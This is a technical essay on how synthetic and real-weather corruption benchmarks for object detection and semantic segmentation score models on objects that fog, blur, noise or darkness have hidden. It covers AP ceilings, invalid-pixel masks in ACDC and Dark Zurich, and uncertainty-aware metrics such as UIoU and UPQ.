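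Other blurs, such as motion blur, make it unclear what the correct box is. Motion blur spreads each point along a line, so a horizontal blur 16 pixels long turns an object 50 pixels wide into a streak 66 pixels wide. The original box then has an IoU of 0.76 with a box around the streak. A blur 100 pixels long makes the streak 150 pixels wide and lowers the IoU to 0.33. Vinaykumar and Kamasani used these two lengths in their strongest setting, 16 pixels for SARD's small frames and 100 pixels for HERIDAL's large frames. They scaled blur to the size of the frame, although most people in both datasets are of medium size by COCO's rule. At that setting, the detectors found 33% to 48% of the people in SARD and almost none in HERIDAL.

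The few remaining detections were mostly well placed. For people whom YOLOv11 found in both the clean and the corrupted SARD images, the two predicted boxes overlapped with an average IoU of at least 0.78 under every corruption. On HERIDAL, even the mildest motion blur lowered the average to 0.62, over 34 remaining detections. Blurred edges therefore matter, but the main problem in this study was that the detector missed people.

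*On the Robustness of Segment Anything* (2023) gives separate evidence on edges, because its model outlines the object at a given point and does not have to find it first. On the smaller half of the objects in street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, most corruptions reduced the overlap with the true outline by less than 15%. Blur reduced the model's scores by more than 30%.

### The highest possible score

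Suppose a corruption makes a fraction *f* of the objects undetectable, and a perfect detector finds all the others with exact boxes and no false alarms. As it works down its list of detections, its precision stays at 1 while its recall climbs from 0 to 1 − *f*. It never gets any further, so precision counts as 0 for every higher level of recall. AP is the area under this curve:

$$\mathrm{AP}_{\max}=(1-f)\times 1+f\times 0=1-f$$

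A copy of COCO's evaluation code on Hugging Face approximates the area using 101 recall levels from 0 to 1. If *f* is 0.2, precision is 1 at 81 of them, so AP is 81/101, or 80.2%.

COCO then averages AP over classes, so the ceiling depends on the average of *f* over classes. A rare class of small objects can therefore lower the ceiling a lot. Suppose a dataset has 900 people, 10% of them undetectable, and 100 traffic lights, 60% of them undetectable. Only 15% of all the objects are undetectable, but the ceiling is 65% because the two classes count equally.

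Misplaced boxes lower average precision (AP) more than hidden objects do. A perfect detector draws no box for a hidden object, so the object counts as one miss. If the object is visible but its original box is now in the wrong place, the detector's correct box counts as a false alarm and the original box counts as a miss. If this happens to a fraction *g* of the objects, spread evenly through the detector's list, precision and maximum recall are both about 1 − *g*, and AP is about (1 − *g*)². When *g* is 0.2, AP is about 64%, compared with 80% when the same fraction of objects is hidden.

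Dividing a detector's score by the ceiling to correct for the lost objects assumes that the detector would have found them in the clean images. But detectors tend to miss small objects even in clean images, and small objects are also the first that a corruption destroys. On clean HERIDAL images, the three detectors in AegisBench missed 21% to 26% of the people.

Suppose a detector finds 60% of the objects in the clean images with no false alarms, and a corruption then hides a fifth of the objects, none of which the detector had found. It still finds the same 60%, but dividing by the ceiling of 0.8 raises its corrupted score to 75%, an apparent gain of 15 points. A second detector with the same clean results loses a quarter of its detections and drops to 45%. Dividing by 0.8 gives 56%, an apparent loss of only 4 points.

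The remedy is to score the clean and corrupted images on the same objects, those still detectable after corruption. Both detectors then score 60/80, or 75%, on the clean images. On the corrupted images, the first stays at 75% and the second falls to 56%, a loss of 19 points. This requires knowing which objects are still detectable, so a single estimate of *f* for the whole benchmark is not enough.

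### Occluded objects

Occlusion makes it harder to classify an object as simply detectable or not, because people can often infer that something is there without seeing much of it. A cyclist behind a parked van, for example, might show only a helmet and one shoulder. COCO's box would go around the visible part, and an annotator can draw it accurately on the clean image. After heavy blur, a patch of bright colour above the van may still suggest a cyclist, but the shoulder has merged with the wall behind. The viewer knows roughly where the cyclist is but has to guess how far the visible part extends. If that part is 20 pixels wide, a box that covers it and has the correct height gives an IoU of 0.67 at 30 pixels wide, which passes the 0.50 threshold, and 0.44 at 45 pixels wide, which fails.

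A detector can also get credit for an object that nobody can see by guessing from context. If it has learned that cars park along kerbs, it may put a box in a foggy gap between two visible cars, and that box will often match the inherited one well enough to count as correct. So 1 − *f* is the ceiling for a detector that reports only what the image shows, but a detector that guesses correctly can exceed it.

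Pathak and colleagues found that the overlap between objects had almost no effect on robustness to pixelation, a result they call counter-intuitive. The number of objects mattered much more, and detectors were very robust when an image had fewer than three. But overlap between labelled objects is a rough measure of occlusion. Two boxes can overlap when neither object hides the other, and a wall or tree with no label can hide most of a person. The robustness measure also compares scores on corrupted images with scores on clean ones, so heavily occluded objects that the detectors missed even in clean images have little influence on it.

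Some corruptions occlude objects. He and colleagues added clouds from 30 crops of real satellite images to their aerial photographs, and their detectors kept 79% to 86% of their clean scores. In their example, detections outside the clouds barely changed, and under the clouds, detection of planes held up better than detection of small vehicles. AegisBench adds a partly transparent layer of flood water, which at its strongest setting covers 39% of the frame on average and reduced the detectors' recall by 40% to 56% relative to clean images. The losses are similar to the share of the frame covered, which suggests that the detectors may have missed the people under the water. However, people might still be visible through it, and nobody has reported how many it covered.

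The program that adds cloud to the images darkens the ground in proportion to the brightness of the cloud above it, so it already calculates how much of the ground shows through at each pixel. Averaging this value over each box would identify the objects under thick cloud without human labour. Blur and noise have no comparable map of visibility, since they act on the whole image and their effect depends on the object.

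### What to do with doubtful boxes

Several detection datasets already have ways of handling objects that are hard to see. The annotators of PASCAL VOC marked some objects as "difficult", and the standard scoring ignores them, so finding or missing them doesn't affect a detector's score. This takes little effort and removes the objects from the ceiling calculation. But the annotators judged the clean photographs, so their marks don't cover objects that only a corruption makes hard to see, such as a pedestrian obscured by added fog. Annotators would have to mark the images again for each corruption and severity.

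COCO has a similar mechanism for crowds. Its code divides the number of correct detections by the number of boxes it does not ignore, according to lines quoted in a PyTorch forum post, *Precision and Recall missunderstanding*. Ignoring every undetectable object would therefore bring the ceiling back to 100%. However, in another copy of the code on Hugging Face, one line reads a box's "ignore" mark and the next overwrites it with the box's "crowd" mark. Adding only "ignore" marks to corrupted COCO images will therefore leave the scores unchanged, and someone who does this may conclude that the doubtful boxes didn't matter. Marking the boxes as crowds does work, but the code then lets several detections match the same box, so duplicates aren't penalized.

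A minimum size is easier still. KITTI requires boxes to be at least 40 pixels tall in its easy category and 25 in its harder ones. For a corruption that shrinks or blurs the image, the minimum could rise with severity. But size is only one influence on visibility. A white boat 12 pixels long on dark water may stay visible under a blur that hides a grey car three times as long. Excluding everything small by COCO's definition would also remove 99% of the birds and drones in AVID, which was built to study them.

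Driving datasets also grade visibility. KITTI's annotators recorded whether each object was fully visible, partly occluded or largely occluded, and nuScenes sorts objects into four bands by the share that is visible. Reporting scores on corrupted images separately for each visibility level would require no extra annotation and would show whether occluded objects account for most of the drop in performance. But these grades only cover occlusion by other objects, so a pedestrian standing in the open counts as fully visible even if heavy noise later makes the pedestrian impossible to find.

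The most direct remedy is to have people label the corrupted images without seeing the clean ones. Nobody seems to have published a version of COCO-C relabelled this way, and neither Michaelis and colleagues nor Becker and colleagues report one. Time is an obvious obstacle, since labelling COCO-C's 375,000 images at one minute each would take 6,250 hours.

Checking a sample would take much less work. Judging 100 objects for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity means 7,500 judgements, and would estimate the share of valid boxes in each combination to within about 10 percentage points. Separate estimates for small, medium and large objects would take 22,500 judgements. Annotators should search the corrupted image before seeing the old box, because the box would reveal where to look and what shape to expect. No annotator should see two versions of the same photograph, because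 they may remember an object from the milder one.

Images that were already dark or foggy when annotators labelled them give some idea of what such a study might find. Vinaykumar and Kamasani ran the YOLOv11 detector they had trained on SARD on 300 real night photographs from VisDrone, a set of drone images mostly of city streets. Annotators had marked 759 people in these photographs, and the detector found 2. Training on darkened images raised this to 4. The city scenes differ from SARD's in more than brightness, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of darkness. But the annotators were able to find the 759 people, so lost information is unlikely to explain why the detector missed nearly all of them.

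## Cityscapes with synthetic fog, noise and blur

A segmentation model must assign a class to every pixel, even where fog or noise has removed the detail needed to identify one, whereas a detector can omit the box for a pedestrian it cannot see. Segmentation models are commonly tested on corrupted versions of Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. Annotators outlined the roads, cars, poles and other classes on the clean photographs. Benchmark makers corrupt the 500 validation photographs but keep every pixel's original label for scoring.

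Cityscapes excludes pixels labelled "void" from the score. But like PASCAL VOC's "difficult" marks, these labels come from the clean images, so a distant pole that disappears in fog still counts as a pole.

A few such pixels can lower the score noticeably, because mean IoU gives every class equal weight. Suppose poles cover 1% of the pixels in a test set and sky covers 10%. Fog hides two-fifths of the pole pixels, which is 0.4% of all pixels, and a model labels them as sky. If it gets every other pixel right, its IoU is 60% for poles and 96% for sky, and its mean over the 19 classes drops by 2.3 points.

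### Kamann and Rother's benchmark

Kamann and Rother (2019), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, ran the first broad study of this kind. They took 16 corruptions from the ImageNet-C code and added three of their own, which imitate camera noise, lens blur and lens distortion. Applied to Cityscapes and two other datasets at several severities, these gave almost 400,000 test images per model. Some of the mean IoU scores on Cityscapes, averaged over severities, are:

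| Corruption | DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 | DeepLabv3+ with MobileNet-V2 | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 72.0 | 80.9 |
| Lens blur | 76.4 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| Motion blur | 64.1 | 53.5 | 58.9 |
| Fog (ImageNet-C) | 64.1 | 47.4 | 67.9 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 27.2 | 12.0 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 13.7 | 12.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |

GSCNN had the best clean score of the 12 models but lost 69 points under JPEG compression. DeepLabv3+ with Xception-71 scored 28 points higher on the same compressed images, so at least 28 points of GSCNN's loss were due to the model itself. Model design also appears to affect the loss under noise. The Xception-71 model uses atrous convolutions, filters that skip over neighbouring pixels to take in a wider area. Replacing them with ordinary filters barely changed its clean score (77.9) but cut its score under Gaussian noise from 14.9 to 7.7.

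The errors under blur are harder to interpret. Kamann and Rother report that models overlooked distant people or confused them with riders, and information loss could well explain those errors. In one of their examples, though, the model also labelled large areas of road as sidewalk. A person would probably still recognize a blurred road from its position and the cars on it.

Kamann and Rother averaged only severities 1 to 3 for every type of noise, including Gaussian, and left out severities 4 and 5 because noise hurt the models so much. They report no check of whether people could still label the noisy pixels. For lens distortion, they kept the labels aligned with the photographs by warping each mask together with its photograph, and they made sure that the warping never blended two class numbers into a third.

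Their measurements show that the same severity level doesn't degrade different datasets equally either. Gaussian noise at severity 3 leaves Cityscapes with a signal-to-noise ratio of 6.8 decibels, slightly worse than PASCAL VOC at severity 5 (7.3 decibels). This is probably because the Cityscapes photographs are darker, so a given amount of noise is larger relative to the signal.

### SemSegBench and newer models

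SemSegBench, the segmentation half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, tests 76 trained models in 2,052 evaluations, using adversarial attacks and the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. Like DetecBench, it sets severity to 3 and uses each model's worst result as its main score. Models with transformer backbones were clearly more robust than convolutional ones. InternImage, a recent model family, did best, but its performance still dropped a lot. The older DeepLabV3 did poorly.

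Scores on clean images have less room to improve. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich, 2026) lists 79.6% for DeepLabV3+ on clean Cityscapes and 83.3% for the newer Mask2Former.

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, the SemSegBench team (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether scores on corrupted Cityscapes predict scores in real bad weather, by comparing them with scores on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs with their own masks. Across models, the average score over the 15 corruptions correlated well with the ACDC score (0.759). The correlation was higher between synthetic and real snow (0.867), but low between synthetic and real fog (0.349). Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals, predicted performance in real fog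 (0.680) better than synthetic fog did.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That is fair for average scores but not for fog alone, where a correlation of 0.349 accounts for only 12% of the variation. One plausible cause is that ImageNet-C's fog does not depend on distance. Even a perfect correlation would concern only how the models rank, which might stay the same if pixels were unreadable.

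### Adding fog by distance

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, built Foggy Cityscapes from the original Cityscapes photographs and the estimated depth at each pixel, so the fog varies properly with distance.

The distances come from a pair of cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two pictures. The resulting depth map has errors and large holes, so Sakaridis and colleagues repair it first. They discard depth values where the colours in the two pictures disagree, then divide the photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour. They fit a flat surface to each patch that has enough good values, and give each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.

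The completed depth map gives the distance ℓ from the camera to the scene at each pixel *x*, in metres. The next step is the transmission *t*, the share of the scene's light that gets through the fog:

$$t(x)=e^{-\beta\,\ell(x)}$$

The coefficient β sets the thickness of the fog. Visibility is by definition the distance at which 5% of the light gets through, about 3/β, so a β of 0.02 per metre means a visibility of 150 m. After smoothing the transmission map in a way that respects the edges in the photograph, the program blends each clear pixel *R* with the atmospheric light *L*, which is the colour of the fog itself:

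$$I(x)=R(x)\,t(x)+L\,\bigl(1-t(x)\bigr)$$

Sunny scenes keep their sharp shadows and look wrong with fog added, so Sakaridis and colleagues selected 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled images, mostly by requiring an overcast sky. They made five foggy versions of this set, with β from 0.005 to 0.06. The foggy images, in their words, "automatically inherit" the annotations of the clear ones.

### How much contrast the fog leaves

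If two surfaces are at the same distance, the term with *L* is the same for both and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference between them in the foggy image is just the original difference multiplied by *t*. For β = 0.02, a difference of 30 grey levels shrinks as follows:

| Distance | Contrast remaining | What is left of 30 grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 67% | 20 |
| 50 m | 37% | 11 |
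| 100 m | 13.5% | 4 |
| 150 m | 5% | 1.5 |
| 200 m | 1.8% | 0.5 |

An 8-bit image stores only whole grey levels, so at 200 m the two surfaces get the same or neighbouring values, and a person is unlikely to see a boundary between them. At 20 m the boundary is still obvious. The clean mask therefore stays valid for the near part of the street but becomes doubtful for the far part, even though the whole image has one nominal severity.

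Whether a labelled object stays visible in fog depends on the distance to its background as well as its own distance. Suppose a pedestrian with a grey level of 60 stands 100 m from the camera, in front of a wall with a level of 90, in fog with a level of 200. If the wall is directly behind the pedestrian, the fog changes their levels to 181 and 185, and the pedestrian's outline almost disappears. If the wall is 200 m from the camera, its level becomes 198, and the pedestrian can still be visible as a dark shape 17 levels below it.

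Distant buildings and the sky both fade to nearly the colour of the fog. "Sky" is then a reasonable answer for all those pixels, but it counts as wrong for the building pixels because the mask is inherited from the original image.

Simulated fog may also leave more detail visible than real fog of the same thickness. The blending formula scales down the noise in the original photograph along with the scene. A real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog, and that noise can easily hide a difference of 4 levels.

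Sakaridis and colleagues scored a segmentation model separately at each range of distance, which is still rare. Fine-tuning it on 498 foggy images with β = 0.01 raised its score at every range, with larger gains beyond 50 m than at shorter distances. Part of the original drop in score on distant pixels must therefore have been avoidable. But the foggy training images also had clean labels, even where the fog hid the scene, and this may teach a model to guess, for example that the grey area above the end of a street is usually sky and the grey area beside it usually buildings.

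They state the assumption about labels explicitly in another experiment. They ran a model on 20,000 clear images and used its output as training labels for the foggy versions, reasoning that both show the same scene and that "recognition results should also be the same for both images ideally". This holds only where the fog leaves enough to recognize. Training on these foggy images did help. When they combined them with the 498 labelled images, another model, RefineNet, improved from 44.3% to 49.7% on 101 real foggy photographs.

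To compare methods of removing fog from the images, Sakaridis and colleagues showed online workers pairs of images and asked which was more suitable for safe driving. They did not ask the workers to name what was in a given patch of fog. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026), which adds rain to the Cityscapes validation images at ten intensities, also includes a large user study of how realistic the rain looks.

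### Detection in synthetic fog

Michaelis and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN on Foggy Cityscapes with the original boxes. They compared three versions of the detector, trained on the clear Cityscapes photographs, on the repainted copies, or on both. The AP scores were:

| Training images | No fog | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.4 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 18.7 |
| Repainted | 28.5 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
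| Both | 36.3 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 26.2 |

In the thickest fog, the standard detector lost 17.7 points, nearly half its score (it does even worse on the average Cityscapes-C corruption). Adding repainted images to its training data recovered 7.5 of those points. The two detectors are equally good in clear weather, so the gain isn't a general improvement. The repainted images had no added fog, so the detector could not have learned from them what fog usually hides. At least those 7.5 points, or 42% of the drop, were therefore not lost because the fog destroyed information. The rest could be due to either fragility or information loss, as with Cityscapes-C.

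The detector trained only on repainted images kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 79% compared with 72% for the one trained on both. But it scored lower than that detector at every fog density, and it may have kept a larger share only because its clear-weather score was lower.

### An exact clean counterpart, and no map of what is readable

Synthetic corruption gives each degraded image an exact clean counterpart, with the same cars, people and camera position. This is almost impossible to arrange on a real street, where traffic has moved by the time the fog comes in. *ROSE-SAM3* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial image segmentation, uses the same reference labels on clean and corrupted images so the scores can be compared directly. It also notes that corruption can remove the fine structures that separate neighbouring regions.

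These datasets usually lack a record of the invalid regions, meaning the pixels whose class annotators could not tell from the degraded image alone. The program that makes the image can sometimes supply one, as with the clouds added to aerial photographs. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) covers part of each Cityscapes image with a rectangle to imitate an obstruction, so the invalid region is the rectangle. The invalid region is less clear-cut in fog, but the transmission map is a good start. Excluding every pixel with a transmission below 5% would remove most of the unidentifiable pixels. It would also remove a few identifiable ones, since a white van and a dark wall that differ by 150 brightness levels without fog might still differ by about 7 at 5% transmission.

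The BRAVO challenge, a 2024 competition for segmentation models, already does something like this. In *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024) added light flares, raindrops and unfamiliar objects to Cityscapes validation images. They computed accuracy on "valid pixels only", excluding pixels behind the brightest part of a flare or under an added object.

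Low scores on the remaining pixels are much better evidence of fragility. One team compared two networks of the same size and design that were pretrained differently. Across the challenge's test sets, which also include real bad weather, the network pretrained on a vast image collection reached a mean IoU of 66.5%, and the one pretrained on ImageNet reached 44.9%. Some of that gap may also exist on clean images.

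Another approach is to keep every pixel but give a model credit for being uncertain. Landgraf and colleagues use the hardest setting of Foggy Cityscapes as one of their tests and measure how often a model is uncertain where its answer is wrong. A model that is uncertain about a hidden pole does well on this measure, even if it picks the wrong class. However, they count a pixel as uncertain only if its uncertainty is above the median for its image, so about half the pixels in every image count as certain. If fog hides 60% of an image, at least about 10% of the pixels will be hidden and still count as certain, whichever model is tested.

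## ACDC and Dark Zurich: labelling what annotators cannot see

A program that adds fog to a photograph can also calculate roughly which pixels the fog hides. In photographs of real weather, people have to mark the unreadable pixels by hand. ACDC does this for 4,006 street photographs from Switzerland, with 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow and 1,006 at night. Each photograph has pixel labels from the 19 Cityscapes classes and an invalid mask, which marks the pixels that annotators could not identify from the photograph alone.

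The method comes from Dark Zurich, an earlier and smaller dataset with 201 labelled photographs of Zurich at night. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, who had already built Foggy Cityscapes, introduced the dataset in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020).

### Two passes over each photograph

Both datasets rely on driving the same route twice, once in bad conditions and once in clear daylight. GPS positions then match each degraded photograph to a clear one taken at nearly the same spot.

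In ACDC's first stage, an annotator sees only the degraded photograph. They label what they can and leave blank any pixel that they cannot assign to a single class with certainty. In the second stage they also get the matched clear photograph and the video that the degraded frame came from, and they can fill in blanks or correct mistakes. In one snowy scene, annotators left an area at the lower right blank in stage 1 and labelled it as road in stage 2, because the road is plain to see in the clear photograph. The invalid mask is the difference between the two stages:

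| Label after stage 1 | Label after stage 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Road | Road, valid |
| Blank | Road | Road, invalid |
| Sidewalk | Road | Road, invalid |
| Blank | Blank | No label, and no part in training or scoring |

The stage 2 labels are partly inherited because they draw on a clear image. The mask records where they do, whereas Foggy Cityscapes has no such record.

This takes a lot of work. ACDC's annotators spent 3.3 hours on an average photograph, or about 13,000 hours on the whole set.

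### What the mask includes and what it misses

The third row of the table is a weakness. If an annotator first labelled a snowy road as sidewalk, the snow may have made the two look alike, and "invalid" is then fair. But the annotator may also have mislabelled a clear pixel by accident, and the mask marks that pixel invalid too. The mask therefore somewhat overstates how much the weather hid.

Dark Zurich's version avoids this problem because the annotator first marks the regions they are sure of, and that map stays fixed after they see the daytime photograph. The drawback is that a pixel still counts as valid if the annotator was sure about it but wrong.

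The last row probably matters most for things that move. A clear daytime photograph from another drive shows the same walls, trees and kerbs, but different traffic. If a pedestrian stands in an unlit doorway, that photograph does not help, and the video helps only if the pedestrian becomes visible in another frame. Pedestrians and cars hidden by darkness are therefore more likely than hidden buildings to stay unlabelled and be excluded from the score.

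Dark Zurich's annotators put class labels on 366.8 million pixels and marked 90.2 million of them, about a quarter, as invalid. At 1,920 × 1,080 pixels per photograph, about 50 million more pixels (12% of the total) have no label, either because they remained unclear or because they show something outside the 19 classes.

To check label quality, Sakaridis and colleagues had different people annotate 20 of the photographs a second time. The two versions agreed on 93.5% of the class labels, and on whether a pixel was invalid for 95% of pixels. Two people who each marked a quarter of the pixels at random would agree on only 62.5%, so annotators clearly share a sense of where a night photograph stops being readable. They are less exact about the borders, and the 5% of pixels they disagreed on add up to a fifth of the invalid area.

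### Night labels made the ordinary way

BDD100K, the driving dataset Michaelis and colleagues used to check their corruption results, has both boxes and pixel labels, which annotators made directly on the degraded frames. But the dataset has no invalid masks or matched photographs in clear conditions.

Sakaridis and colleagues inspected all 345 of BDD100K's densely labelled night images and found severe errors in about 70% of them, especially in dark areas, where annotators often labelled sky as building. They kept only 87 images for their own tests. They believe clearly defined invalid regions and daytime photographs help prevent such errors.

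This is plausible because an unlit building and the sky above it can both be black, and an annotator who has to draw a boundary between them will guess. But nobody had the same annotators label the same images under both protocols, so haste or poor checking could also explain some of the errors.

A guessed label may be wrong, whereas an inherited label is true even when the image doesn't show it. If the guess is wrong, a model that correctly recognizes the sky loses points. Having people label the corrupted images from scratch therefore won't fix a benchmark unless they can also record that they cannot tell what something shows.

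### A score that accepts "cannot tell"

With a class label and a validity mark for each pixel, a benchmark can accept two answers on an invalid pixel: its true class, or "invalid". Sakaridis and colleagues built this into a score called uncertainty-aware IoU (UIoU). For one class it is

$$\mathrm{UIoU}=\frac{TP+TI}{TP+TI+FP+FN+FI}$$

Taking "pole" as the class, the five pixel counts are:

- *TP*, true positives: pole pixels that the model labels as pole
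- *FP*, false positives: pixels of other classes that the model labels as pole
- *FN*, false negatives: pole pixels that the model gives to another class
- *TI*, true invalids: pole pixels where the model answers "invalid" and the mask agrees
- *FI*, false invalids: pole pixels where the model answers "invalid" but annotators could identify them

If the model never answers "invalid", *TI* and *FI* are zero and the formula becomes ordinary IoU.

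Suppose a test set has 100 pole pixels, 80 of them clear and 20 lost in darkness. A model labels 70 of the clear ones and 5 of the dark ones correctly, gives the other 25 to wrong classes, and also labels 10 sky pixels as pole. It could then start declining to label some pixels:

| What the model does | TP | TI | FP | FN | FI | UIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every pixel | 75 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 75/110 = 68% |
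| Declines on the 20 dark pixels | 70 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 90/110 = 82% |
| Declines on 20 clear pixels it had right | 55 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 20 | 55/110 = 50% |

If the model instead marks a clear pole pixel that it had mislabelled as "invalid", the score for poles stays the same, because a false negative becomes a false invalid. Another class may gain slightly. For example, if the pixel had been labelled "sky", the change removes a false positive for sky.

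So a model should decline, roughly, when the chance that annotators marked the pixel invalid is higher than the chance that its best guess is right. For example, a model might be 80% sure that a black area above a roofline is sky, because of its position, and 95% sure that no annotator could tell. Declining is the better choice, even though the guess would usually have been right. If the model guesses anyway and is correct, it gets the same credit as if it had declined.

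Most segmentation models have no "invalid" output, so Sakaridis and colleagues use the probability that a model assigns to its top class as its confidence, and treat every pixel below some threshold as "invalid". They also prove that if a model is less confident on every invalid pixel than on any valid one, and makes at least one error involving an invalid pixel, then some threshold gives a UIoU above its ordinary IoU. Labelling pixels as invalid at that threshold removes errors on invalid pixels without changing the predictions on valid ones.

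Real models don't separate valid from invalid pixels so neatly. The four models tested on Dark Zurich had not learned to make this distinction, but all of them gained 2 to 3 points at their best threshold. Their order hardly changed, so ordinary IoU may be good enough for ranking them.

The best confidence threshold is known only after seeing the results, so ACDC uses AUIoU, the mean of UIoU over many thresholds between 0 and 1. A model that reports 100% confidence everywhere never declines to label a pixel at any threshold, so its AUIoU equals its ordinary IoU.

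### How much of the error is in unreadable pixels

ACDC's makers trained the segmentation model DeepLabv3+ on their photographs and scored its predictions with three different confidence maps. The first is constant at 100%. The second is the network's own confidence. The third is the true invalid mask, so that the model declines on exactly the pixels annotators could not identify. The AUIoU scores were:

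| Confidence map | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Network's own | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| True mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

The gap between the first and last rows is the number of points the model loses through errors on invalid pixels, because the true mask removes the penalty for all of those errors and changes nothing else. The gap is 3.3 points overall, 7.9 at night and only 1.5 in rain or snow.

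Most of this model's error comes from pixels that annotators could identify from the photograph alone. Even with the true mask, these pixels leave the model 26.7 points short of a perfect score, and 32.9 short at night. Unreadable pixels account for about a ninth of the total error and a fifth of the error at night.

That split leaves out the pixels that stayed blank after stage 2. Some of the 26.7 points must also come from the labels themselves, because Dark Zurich's annotators disagreed on 6.5% of pixels. DeepLabv3+ had also trained on ACDC's final labels, including those on invalid pixels, so it may have learned what usually lies in the dark parts of a street. A model without that training might lose more there.

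The split also covers all of the model's errors, many of which it would have made on a clear day. Splitting only the fall in score requires a clear-weather score from the same streets. The latest version of ACDC makes this possible by adding labels for 1,503 of the matched clear photographs. Traffic differs between the paired photographs, so the match is less exact than with synthetic fog. This version also adds outlines of individual vehicles and people.

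Training data affects the score far more than the mask does. DeepLabv3+ scores 41.6 on ACDC when trained only on Cityscapes and 70.0 when trained on ACDC, with the same test photographs and labels. Some of the 28.4-point gain may come from better guesses on invalid pixels, but many of the pixels that the Cityscapes-trained model got wrong must have been readable.

The true mask raises the scores of two older models about as much as it raises DeepLabv3+'s. RefineNet rises from 65.3 to 68.8 and DeepLabv2 from 55.3 to 58.9. DeepLabv3+ beats DeepLabv2 by 14.7 points without the mask and 14.4 with it, so nearly all of its advantage is on readable pixels. One would expect this if the invalid pixels contain little usable information.

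A network's own confidence was a poor substitute for the mask. Using it lowered DeepLabv3+'s average score from 70.0 to 67.8. The average includes strict confidence thresholds, at which a model declines to label many clear pixels that it had labelled correctly, and this loss outweighs its gain in dark regions. The Dark Zurich models benefited from using their confidence only because each was scored at its best threshold. ACDC also tested a network that learned its confidence from the invalid masks. It scored 52.0, compared with 53.0 when its confidence was fixed at 100% everywhere.

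### MUSES: separate objects and more sensors

An annotator may be sure that a pixel on the blurred border between two parked cars shows a car without knowing which car. ACDC's mask cannot record this. *MUSES* (Brödermann, Bruggemann and colleagues, 2024) extended the two-stage protocol to cover this case, using 2,500 street photographs taken in Switzerland by day and by night, in clear weather, fog, rain and snow.

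Their car also carried a radar, a lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and an event camera (which registers changes in brightness at each pixel). In stage 1, annotators see only the ordinary photograph. In stage 2, they get the lidar and event data, brightened copies of the photograph, neighbouring video frames and a clear-weather recording of the same place. Comparing the two stages gives each pixel one of three marks: not difficult, difficult instance (the class is clear but the individual object isn't) or difficult class. Annotation took 4.6 hours per photograph, split evenly between the stages.

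With the extra evidence in stage 2, annotators labelled 78.5% of all pixels, up from about 68% after stage 1, and the final labels contain about 1.5 times as many objects. They marked 24.5% of pixels as difficult class, close to the share marked invalid in Dark Zurich.

Brödermann and colleagues then scored one model, Mask2Former, against both sets of labels. They used panoptic quality (PQ), which combines how many objects and regions a model finds with how well it outlines them:

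$$\mathrm{PQ}=\frac{\text{sum of the IoUs of all matched pairs}}{TP+\tfrac12 FP+\tfrac12 FN}$$

A predicted segment matches a true one if their IoU is above 0.5. *TP* is the number of matched pairs, *FP* the number of unmatched predicted segments and *FN* the number of unmatched true segments.

Mask2Former scored 58.0 against the stage 1 labels and 46.9 against the final ones. The model and photographs were the same, so the 11.1-point difference is entirely due to labels that annotators added or changed in stage 2. This is a fairly direct measure of how much a model's score drops when it is graded on things people could not see in the picture.

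It probably overstates that effect, however. By the end of stage 2, annotators had spent twice as long on each photograph, and a second look finds things that the first missed. The brightened copies also contain no information that wasn't in the original file. If a dark car differs from the road by three grey levels, a person may see it only after brightening, but a model could in principle detect it without. Such pixels are "difficult" for a person even though the original image still contains the information needed to label them.

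Under uncertainty-aware panoptic quality (UPQ), a model can also get credit for being uncertain about objects. When matching predicted objects to labelled ones, UPQ ignores pixels that the model correctly flags as difficult, then fills them in with their true labels to compute the IoU. Pixels that the model wrongly flags count as errors. Suppose a raindrop on the lens covers 55 of a car's 100 pixels, and the model outlines the other 45. Under ordinary PQ the IoU is 0.45, so the car counts as missed and the outline as a false alarm. If the model flags the 55 covered pixels and the annotators' map agrees, the 45 visible pixels match perfectly, and filling in the other 55 gives an IoU of 1.

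Class confidence and object confidence each need a threshold, so Brödermann and colleagues average UPQ over a 16 × 16 grid of threshold pairs. Mask2Former scored 46.9 with constant confidence and 75.2 with the true difficulty maps. As with ACDC, confidence derived from the model's own outputs did worse than constant confidence, scoring 44.3.

The gap of 28.3 points between constant confidence and the true maps is far larger than ACDC's 3.3, but it does not show that more information was lost. PQ counts a small distant car as much as a large nearby one, and small distant objects disappear first. The matching rule is also lenient, since an object counts as found when correctly flagged pixels cover more than half of it, even if the model missed the part that was visible. For countable things such as cars and people, the true maps raise the score from 31.3 to 71.2.

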